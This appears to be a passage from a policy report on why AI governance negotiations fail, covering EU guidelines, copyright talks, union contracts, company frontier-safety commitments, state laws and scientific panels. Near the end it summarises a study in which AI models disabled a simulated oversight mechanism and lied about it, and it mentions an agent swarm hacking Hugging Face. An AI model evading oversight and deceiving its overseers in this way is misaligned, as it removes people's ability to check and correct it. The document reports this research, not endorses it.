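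Metzinger says that industry members then pressed to remove the term from the whole document. The published guidelines instead discuss "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document. Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, blames in particular the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. This account therefore comes mainly from people who lost the argument. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment, but he too helped draft text that the group left out.

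The group also deleted a section on long-term risks, this time because the ethicists disagreed about the danger itself. Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might one day become independent of people, which they considered very unlikely but worth mentioning. Two other scholars, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the warning stayed. The group kept only a footnote saying that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. The threat probably worked because the group had so few ethicists that it could not easily lose two of them just before publication.

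Metzinger stayed in the group to the end. In an op-ed excerpted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was "not proud" of, but also the best in the world on the subject. He accused companies of "ethics washing", or prolonging ethical debates to delay regulation. The group's timetable lends that charge some support, since members had suspended their discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines.

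The suspension was temporary, however. In June 2019 the same group asked the Commission to ban the mass scoring of citizens. The digital rights organisation Access Now welcomed this recommendation but criticised the rest of the report. EPIC's *Civil Society Groups Urge EU to Prohibit Certain Red-Line Uses of AI* (2021) describes a letter in which 62 organisations, pressing from outside the group, sought bans on social scoring, predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance. The AI Act now bans social scoring and restricts the other two. Since people inside and outside the group had asked for much the same thing, it is hard to know whose requests led to these rules.

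### A year in the Partnership on AI

Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a nonprofit where they could work on good practice with civil society and academics. Access Now joined hoping to shape policies and create ways to hold companies accountable. It warned at the time that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year. In its resignation letter, it wrote that it had enjoyed meeting other members but saw "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". The researcher Ben Green quoted another complaint from the letter, that the Partnership had not changed the attitude of its member companies.

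Terah Lyons, who ran the Partnership, told VentureBeat that it worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour. Both accounts could be true, because a company may change a product after a private conversation that other members never hear about. But the Partnership made this difficult to check. It had published a paper opposing the use of algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, but it rarely disclosed which members had contributed to such papers, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had supported the position or just tolerated it.

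The main argument against token participation is that a rights group's name on the membership list makes a forum look representative, whether or not anyone acts on the group's advice. Four months after the resignation, Finlay (2021) made the Partnership's case in *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report*, arguing that the field needs a community that crosses sectors. Such a community can be valuable even if it settles nothing, but a small organisation has to decide whether taking part is worth the staff time.

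### Why British creators got no code

The UK Intellectual Property Office (2023) set up a working group in June 2023 to write a voluntary code on AI and copyright. The Next Web's *UK fails to reach consensus on AI copyright code* (2024) lists participants including Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Stability AI on one side, and the BBC, the British Library and the Financial Times on the other. The code was supposed to make it easier for developers to get licences. According to the law firm Linklaters, creators also wanted developers to be more open about what they trained on, because people can't enforce their rights if they don't know who has used their work.

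In February 2024 the government conceded that the group would not agree "an effective voluntary code" (Mishcon de Reya, *Government confirms failure to reach agreement on copyright/AI Code of Practice*, 2024). A lawyer told City AM that nobody should have expected AI companies to produce one (*AI code of conduct ‘always doomed to fail’ say UK lawyers*).

The Intellectual Property Office had warned that if the talks failed, "legislation could be considered". If a code would cost a developer 5 and a strict law would cost it 20, the developer should accept the code only when refusing would raise the chance of the strict law by more than 25 percentage points. A promise to consider legislation hardly raises the chance that much, and the eventual law might even suit the developer better than the code.

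Nearly two years after the talks collapsed, the developers had lost very little by refusing to agree. In December 2024 the British government proposed letting them train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Creators campaigned against the plan, and the House of Lords voted repeatedly to make developers disclose which works they used. But the data law that Parliament passed in June 2025 only required the government to report on the subject. The courts had not helped creators much either. Getty Images, which sells photographs, sued Stability AI but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. It lost most of the rest of the case in November 2025.

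### Why Hollywood's writers did get limits

When the Writers Guild of America negotiated with the studios in spring 2023, the studios rejected its proposals on AI and offered annual meetings about technology instead, which would have been a purely procedural agreement. The writers were on strike from May until 27 September. Michigan Public (2023) reports that the strike stalled production of films and television shows, and that 99% of the members who voted approved the resulting contract.

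Under that contract, studios can't treat text written by AI as a writer's source material, a practice that could have reduced the writer's credit and pay. They can't force writers to use AI, and they must tell a writer if any material they hand over was generated by AI. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees. The two sides didn't have to agree on whether a machine could write a good film to accept these terms. The contract did not settle whether studios may train AI on scripts, and the guild reserved the right to object.

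The Writers Guild of America and the studios renegotiated in 2026 without a strike. Fortune (2026) reports that they reached a deal within weeks, and guild members ratified it by 4,282 votes to 456 (Writers Guild of America, *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP*, 2026). The contract runs until May 2030 and keeps the 2023 protections. According to Screen Daily, studios must now notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work for training generative AI, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence and payment.

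The writers got notice and a conversation about training, but no veto or guaranteed fee. Michele Mulroney, president of the guild's western branch, described an industry that was contracting while health costs rose. A strike is a weaker threat when studios are already making fewer shows, so the guild may have had less bargaining power than in 2023, or it may have cared more about its health fund.

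### Disagreement or a cheap refusal?

The lack of a shared diagnosis does not by itself explain why talks failed, because the writers apparently succeeded without one. They feared that AI would replace them or cut their pay, while the studios wanted to keep their options open. The studios gave way after months without new scripts, and there is no sign that they had adopted the writers' view of AI.

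The comparison is imperfect. American labour law requires studios to bargain with the guild, but nobody had to attend NTIA's meetings. The writers were also negotiating about a familiar job with known employers. And AI wrote poor scripts in 2023, so the studios may have given up little at the time by accepting limits on its use.

Facial recognition is a cleaner comparison because the technology and the dispute over consent stayed much the same. Companies refused to require permission in a voluntary code, and Meta paid $2.05 billion in two states where the law required it. The cost of refusing probably mattered more to companies than their beliefs about the harm. A company could have fully agreed with advocates about the dangers of secret tracking and still preferred not to ask permission, because many people would have said no.

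Disagreement about the danger better explains one result, the removal of long-term risks from the EU guidelines. Dignum and Floridi were not defending a product. Evidence might have convinced them that superintelligence was a realistic worry, but a fine or a strike would not have.

Neither explanation fully fits the British case. The developers had little to lose by refusing, but the creators also had reason to hold out, because they believed existing copyright law supported their position. Each side could expect a better result from Parliament or a judge than from the other side. A threat of legislation therefore works best when both sides expect the law to contain similar terms.

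Many affected groups have no equivalent of a strike. If an illustrator stops drawing, a company still has the pictures it already copied, and people may never find out that a camera identified them in the street. These groups depend on others, usually regulators or courts, to penalize those who refuse their demands.

### When to stay and when to leave

The advocates who left NTIA's talks wanted to stop spending time on a failed process. EFF explained that the companies would not accept even the most modest protections. Leaving also stopped the companies from presenting the code as something consumers had agreed to. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016), the "one good thing" about the finished text was that it helped to make the case for legislation.

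When critics walk out, the people who remain write the rules. EFF itself observed that nobody was left in the room to speak for consumers. Staying might have improved some of the code's wording, though probably not on consent. At the time the advocates left, the industry side had listed the points it would accept, and the final code barely went beyond them. Grant's organisation had stayed in NTIA's earlier talks on mobile apps and ended up with a code it could not support.

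The EU expert group is a better example of why critics might stay. Its members got detailed advice into the guidelines, including that developers should assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before building it. They were also still there when the group turned to policy and recommended a ban on citizen scoring. They had a reason to be patient that the advocates in Washington lacked, because the Commission was preparing to legislate.

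A threat to leave is most useful when the text is not yet final and the organisers need the person making it. Dignum and Floridi met both conditions. Access Now, by contrast, was one member among many in a forum with no deadline, and its departure brought publicity but no visible concession. A group that stays can insist on the right to publish a dissent, so that its presence does not count as consent.

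### Outside the room

Some critics now put direct pressure on companies that refuse their demands. In June 2026, WIRED revealed that Meta had put facial recognition code into the phone app for its smart glasses. Quintin and Alajaji (2026) report in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry* that the company removed the code within days. For this one product, bad publicity achieved in a week what 16 months of talks had not. But Meta can still reverse its decision wherever the law does not require consent.

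Other critics have gone to court. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and object to five practices, including developing AI that improves itself. The day after the filing, no company had responded and no court had ruled.

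The plaintiffs in this case about catastrophic risk have different priorities. They include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Their complaint quotes the companies' own executives on the danger. An executive in a voluntary forum can agree that AI might destroy humanity and then decline every remedy, but plaintiffs can use the same remark as evidence in court.

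The evidence may not be enough to win the suit, because a judge could decide that a warning about future models does not make today's research unlawful, or that a question this large belongs to Congress. The suit may also have an unwelcome side effect if company lawyers respond by telling executives not to voice their fears. Even so, it could strengthen critics in later talks by making the companies less sure that they can refuse without consequences. Swenson notes that the suit follows a midterm election in which Democrats, who want regulation, won back control of Congress.

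### Citizens' assemblies

Lawsuits and forums both favour people backed by organisations. A *citizens' assembly* instead brings together randomly chosen members of the public, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 people agreed on 20 proposals in November 2025.

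Much of this work is still being planned. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in two successive reports, and its vice chair was still urging the government to set one up in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* proposes a permanent assembly for Britain.

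The best evidence that such an exercise can change a rule comes from Taiwan. In March 2024 its digital ministry brought together about 450 randomly selected people online to discuss scams and false information, including adverts with AI-generated celebrities. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to verify who pays for adverts, as participants had wanted. The government already had strong reasons to act against fraud, so the assembly's influence on the law is uncertain. Its advantage over the forums in Washington and London was that the ministry was prepared to legislate whether or not the platforms agreed.

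## Do commitments that apply only if a danger appears get round the disagreement?

Where nobody can penalize a party for refusing to agree, negotiators can try to reduce what it gives up by agreeing, and conditional commitments are one way to do this. Each commitment specifies a capability, a test for it, a threshold, and the safeguard or halt required if a model crosses that threshold. The capability might be helping someone with a biology degree to make a pathogen. The company could test for it by comparing how far such people get with and without the model. If the model helps them more than the threshold allows, the company must block those answers and guard the model's weights more closely, and it must hold the model back until it has done so.

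Holden Karnofsky argued for these commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. People who doubt the danger can sign because they expect the commitments never to take effect, while people who expect the danger get safeguards that are ready in time.

Anthropic, which Karnofsky later joined, had adopted the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalls hoping that other companies would copy it. The company also expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other developers and governments to act. The policy was therefore meant to help the parties agree about the risks, as well as to work without that agreement.

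### The promises made in Seoul

Other companies did copy it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris, with thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

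That last promise committed the companies to a common procedure for writing down what they feared, but let each choose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". Not every signatory met the deadline, though about a dozen companies had published a framework by the end of 2025.

### Three companies and one risk

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set internal triggers for stricter safety requirements. The frameworks differ in how they treat a given risk, such as AI that automates AI research. The fear is that recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models that build better ones still, would happen faster than people could check the results.

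| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest threshold | AI could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed because of automation | AI does the work of a superhuman researcher, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost, or progress runs at, say, twice its 2020–2024 speed |
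| Who decides | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google's internal governance bodies |
| If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | No promise to wait | May relax its own requirements after saying so publicly | May depend on whether others adopt similar measures |

If automation tripled the speed of AI progress, it would cross Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's twofold thresholds, but not the fivefold threshold at which OpenAI promised to halt development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI also had a lower threshold, with milder consequences, for models that work like a good mid-career research engineer. All three companies accept that automated research could be dangerous, but their different thresholds show that they disagree about how much of it is too much.

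The companies also chose different risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track. OpenAI took persuasion off its list in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess both cyberattacks and manipulation. OpenAI will track a risk only if, among other things, it can measure the risk and the harm would be sudden or irreversible. This leaves out slow harms such as the loss of illustrators' jobs, though it may be a sensible way to keep the list short.

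Insiders judge the results in all three companies, though Anthropic has added some checks. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must also approve a risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals already pose. For its most capable models, the company must also get an outside review if it has cut important information from the public version of the report. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

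### When the thresholds came close

Anthropic's first policy included a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more tests and preparation. It explained that the capabilities it originally had in mind would not require stricter safeguards. The company may well have been right, but a sceptic and a worrier who had both relied on the threshold as a warning sign would have found that one company could decide it no longer counted as one.

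In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons for the first time. That month it also narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came mainly from many people getting round the filters, and hardly at all from the few employees able to steal a model.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if safety fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which stated that the system "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The new version listed what Anthropic would do whatever its rivals did separately from what it thought the whole industry should do, and the company wrote that it could not commit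 to the industry-wide list on its own.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but admitted that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking others to do the same. The second reason was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The third was that one company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which judged that security against top-priority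 operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible".

These reasons have some merit, because if a careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace of development. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" when it explained the change to Business Insider.

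Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic can truthfully reply that it had always called the policy a living document, but this is a poor defence, because people who accept a conditional commitment in place of a law need it to hold when the condition gets close. A promise is easy to sign when the signer doesn't expect to have to act on it. If the signer can also rewrite the promise when having to act looks likely, they never have to give up much.

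The 2026 policy contains a different kind of conditional commitment, one that depends on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will match those safeguards, delaying if necessary. Anthropic does not promise to delay in the case that seems most likely, a close race with at least one careless competitor, although it writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. Both promises also depend on evidence about what competitors are doing in private, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack.

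When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the decision, and to stay more protective than the rival. It also moved persuasion out of the framework because it thought usage rules could deal with it better. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that it had quietly stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned models, versions trained further for a particular purpose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, announced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. Safety cases put more of the burden of proof on the developer than a test for danger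 does, but OpenAI still decides what counts as proof.

Mengesha points out that a clause like OpenAI's works in the wrong direction, because its trigger loosens the safeguards. The paper proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for a set of imagined emergencies, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what they would spend. Parties who can't agree on how likely an emergency is can still disclose how they would respond to it. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger occurred. This would fix the main weakness of the company frameworks, which is that they carry no financial penalty for breaking a promise. The registry would still need someone to decide whether a trigger had occurred.

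### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois require each large developer to publish its own framework and report serious incidents. Their laws do not set a threshold that every company must use.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come through weapons, through cyberattacks or other crimes committed without human oversight, or through a model that evades control. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards within that definition, and the state can fine them for breaking their published framework. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315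 takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

This makes a voluntary promise binding for as long as the company keeps it in its framework. A developer in California may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would have made a change like Anthropic's more visible without preventing it. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which contains its more ambitious promises, remains voluntary.

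Still, legislators who disagreed about AI could pass these laws because they did not have to choose between a twofold and a fivefold speed-up. Once several companies have published frameworks and reported incidents in a similar form, regulators can compare them. If one company's threshold is far higher than everyone else's, that company will at least have to explain why. Auditors in Illinois may be able to check whether companies do what they claim, but they will have less to report about a company that faithfully follows a lax framework.

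### Agreeing in advance on how a restriction ends

States could also restrict AI from the start and agree in advance on what would lift the restriction. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in Anthropic's biological tests, a conditional commitment lets a company carry on until someone shows that the danger is real, while a restriction makes it wait until someone shows that the danger has passed.

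Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that China and the members of NATO cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and asks what should allow them to raise the cap. Past treaties offer little help. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, ozone and climate, and found none that specified what achievement would end the agreement entirely, though most explain how a dissatisfied member may leave.

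Each of the obvious conditions has a flaw. A time limit is easy to verify, but it doesn't measure danger, and developers could spend the last years preparing to race as soon as it expired. A run of years without serious AI incidents is also easy to check, but someone who wanted the cap to stay could cause an incident, and a safe record under the cap would not show that AI was safe without it. A council of experts could judge the danger more directly, but a government worried mainly about unemployment might reject the verdict of a council that had thought mainly about rogue AI. Finke therefore observes that an accurate condition requires states to agree on why they limited AI.

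Finke proposes postponing that argument. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice, about the time the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Like the Vienna Convention on ozone, the treaty would leave the hard decisions for later, but unlike the convention, it would begin with limits.

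Under this plan, a member that thinks the danger is exaggerated can reject every condition, wait five years and refuse to extend the cap. If the cap instead continued until everybody agreed to lift it, the most worried member could keep it in place, and sceptics would probably not join. Choosing the default therefore brings back much of the original dispute. Finke also assumes that states willing to negotiate such a treaty would regard AI as about as dangerous as they regarded nuclear war in the 1960s. They would therefore agree on much of the diagnosis before they began.

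### Slowing down alone

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that the industry slow down without waiting for a treaty. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had been badly misaligned but not yet very capable, and he feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

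The essay set out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two needed agreement, and Amodei noted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, from which the essay took its title, had made a similar point.

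Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on the pace of AI development can benefit whichever company is ahead, which is a good reason for someone else to set the limit but doesn't make it a bad idea.

In November, Anthropic went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law with compulsory risk assessments, testing and a speed limit on self-improvement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had meanwhile delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after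 training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Both can be right, because the company may lose six weeks of commercial advantage while its researchers carry on with the models they already have.

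The waiting period would do more if Anthropic kept to it. Lifland estimates that waiting 14 days after every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither confirms the other, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the numbers are. The estimates also count only the time gained, but six weeks spent making the weights harder to steal could be worthwhile even if the next model arrived on the same day.

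Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators with access to its training schedule could check.

The people who want a slowdown do not agree on its length either. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström wants the car to stop. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so wants a pause followed by an international deal. Amodei considers a pause neither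 feasible nor desirable, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Anthropic's next promise is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which it plans to publish by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It is due to start pretraining its next model the same month.

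## Do scientific panels produce a shared diagnosis?

Conditional commitments depend on both sides trusting whoever judges whether the danger has appeared. A scientific panel could help make that judgment, or at least give companies, ministers and critics the same evidence to argue from, as shared monitoring did for acid rain. Governments have set up two such panels for AI. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the UN's meeting in Geneva. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

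### Who controls the text?

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the team of more than 30 writers, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the content. Advisers nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN sent technical comments, as did civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate. The senior advisers had very different views of the risks. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest economic effects.

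The UN's panel has 40 members from every region. The secretary-general drew up a shortlist and member states made the appointments. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the content. It describes the result as a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

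Governments argued about this independence when they negotiated the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any government influence. Both positions were reasonable. Scientists are more credible when no government can steer them, but a country with few AI researchers may suspect that an "independent" panel will mostly reflect the concerns of countries with many.

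The climate panel, the IPCC, gives governments much more control. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes its process. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists selects the authors for expertise and a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes. The authors meet repeatedly and try to agree by argument, without voting. If they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and may describe alternative interpretations. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

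| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing experts | Nominate advisers to the writers | Appoint the members | Nominate authors, whom a bureau selects |
| Who has the last word on the text | The writers | The members | Governments, for the summary |
| How dissent appears | Passages on where experts disagree | A general disclaimer, and passages on some disputes | Standard terms for uncertainty, alternative interpretations, dissenting comments |
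| Time between main reports | About a year | A year | Six to seven years |

Line-by-line approval lets a reluctant government weaken a sentence, but it also makes it harder for that government to dismiss the sentence as somebody else's opinion. The two AI panels gave up this advantage in return for speed and control over their own wording. Speed matters a great deal because, if an AI panel took as long as the climate panel, a report due now would have been under way two years before ChatGPT existed.

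Before governments created the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise between scientific independence and political legitimacy, in which an advisory council would review the annual report and add footnotes. A government's objection would then appear alongside the scientists' text without replacing it. This seems better than line-by-line approval for a fast-moving subject, though a government that has only added a footnote has not accepted the rest of the report.

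Bommasani, a member of the safety report's writing group, also distinguishes between synthesising evidence and forming a consensus. The safety report's writers synthesise evidence and identify existing agreement. Bommasani thought in 2025 that nobody was forming a consensus on AI policy, and wanted NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, to take this on. If that is right, the safety report was not designed to produce a shared diagnosis among people who lacked one, although it could still show them where they differ.

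### Evidence without recommendations

Neither panel is supposed to recommend policies. Bengio and colleagues aim to inform policymaking without making specific recommendations. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel's co-chairs made no recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work on evidence. Governments that favour opposite policies can then use the same report. In effect, they have agreed on how to collect evidence.

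The UN panel sometimes endorses policies as well as reporting evidence. It writes that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and it calls a UN-based platform a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to talk. These may be good ideas, but they give a minister who dislikes them a reason to distrust the evidence presented with them.

Even a panel that makes no recommendations has to choose which subjects to cover. The 2025 safety report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work. This was reasonable, because evidence on these risks is scarce and a careful synthesis is most useful there. But someone worried mainly about discrimination will find less on it in the second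 edition than in the first, much as human rights groups found less on their concerns in the third draft of the EU code.

### Two accounts of loss of control

The safety report treats loss of control as an open dispute. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts find this implausible, while others believe it could end in human extinction. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Identifying these differences helps the two sides more than averaging their estimates would, because they can see which questions to argue about.

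In one laboratory study the authors cite, researchers gave AI models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about what they had done. Models had also become better at recognising when someone was testing them. But AI agents still failed at long tasks, and they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for copies of themselves. The authors conclude that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and that the evidence could not show whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would become that dangerous.

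The United Nations panel is more alarmed. It writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't adequately manage this risk. It adds that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of agents breaking them is accumulating. But the panel doesn't mention the experts who find loss of control implausible in its passage on the subject. It also doesn't include loss of control in its examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as productivity, jobs and the malicious use of biology.

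The panel describes the dispute over AI's economic effects well. It reports forecasts that differ by a factor of ten, and explains that experts disagree mostly about how labour markets will absorb AI rather than how fast AI will advance. It could have done the same for loss of control. The UN report warns of this risk but doesn't explain why other scientists doubt it, so a sceptical reader may well dismiss the warning.

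Neither report gives a probability of losing control. Later events have fit the UN panel's tone better. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face only five months after Bengio and colleagues wrote that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. But the incident fell far short of the irreversible outcome that they define as loss of control.

### Two accounts of abuse imagery

Both reports treat AI-generated abuse imagery as a harm that is already happening, though its scale and which remedies work remain uncertain. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom said that somebody had generated intimate images of them without their consent. They also cite a 2023 study of an openly available dataset from which developers had built well-known image generators, which turned out to contain hundreds of child sexual abuse images. But they warn that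 most of the evidence comes from incident databases and journalism, that victims often don't report what happened, and that nobody knows how common the problem is in schools.

The UN panel gives larger numbers with fewer caveats. It cites an estimate, without a margin of error, that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. That figure covers only what the charity examined, which may be a small part of what exists. The panel writes that such material is "increasing exponentially", but gives a count for only one year.

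The safety report notes that labels and detection tools can't solve the problem, because an image of child abuse does harm even when everyone knows a machine made it. Removing sexual content from a model's training data looks more promising. The UN panel adds that offenders can train an open model further on abuse material, which developers can do little to prevent after release. It suggests that developers assess how their systems affect children's rights.

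The G7 leaders and the EU have acted despite these uncertainties because they already shared a view of the harm. The reports may help them choose better remedies, but they did not need the reports to agree on the diagnosis. There is no shared diagnosis of loss of control, and the panels have much weaker evidence on it.

### The evidence dilemma

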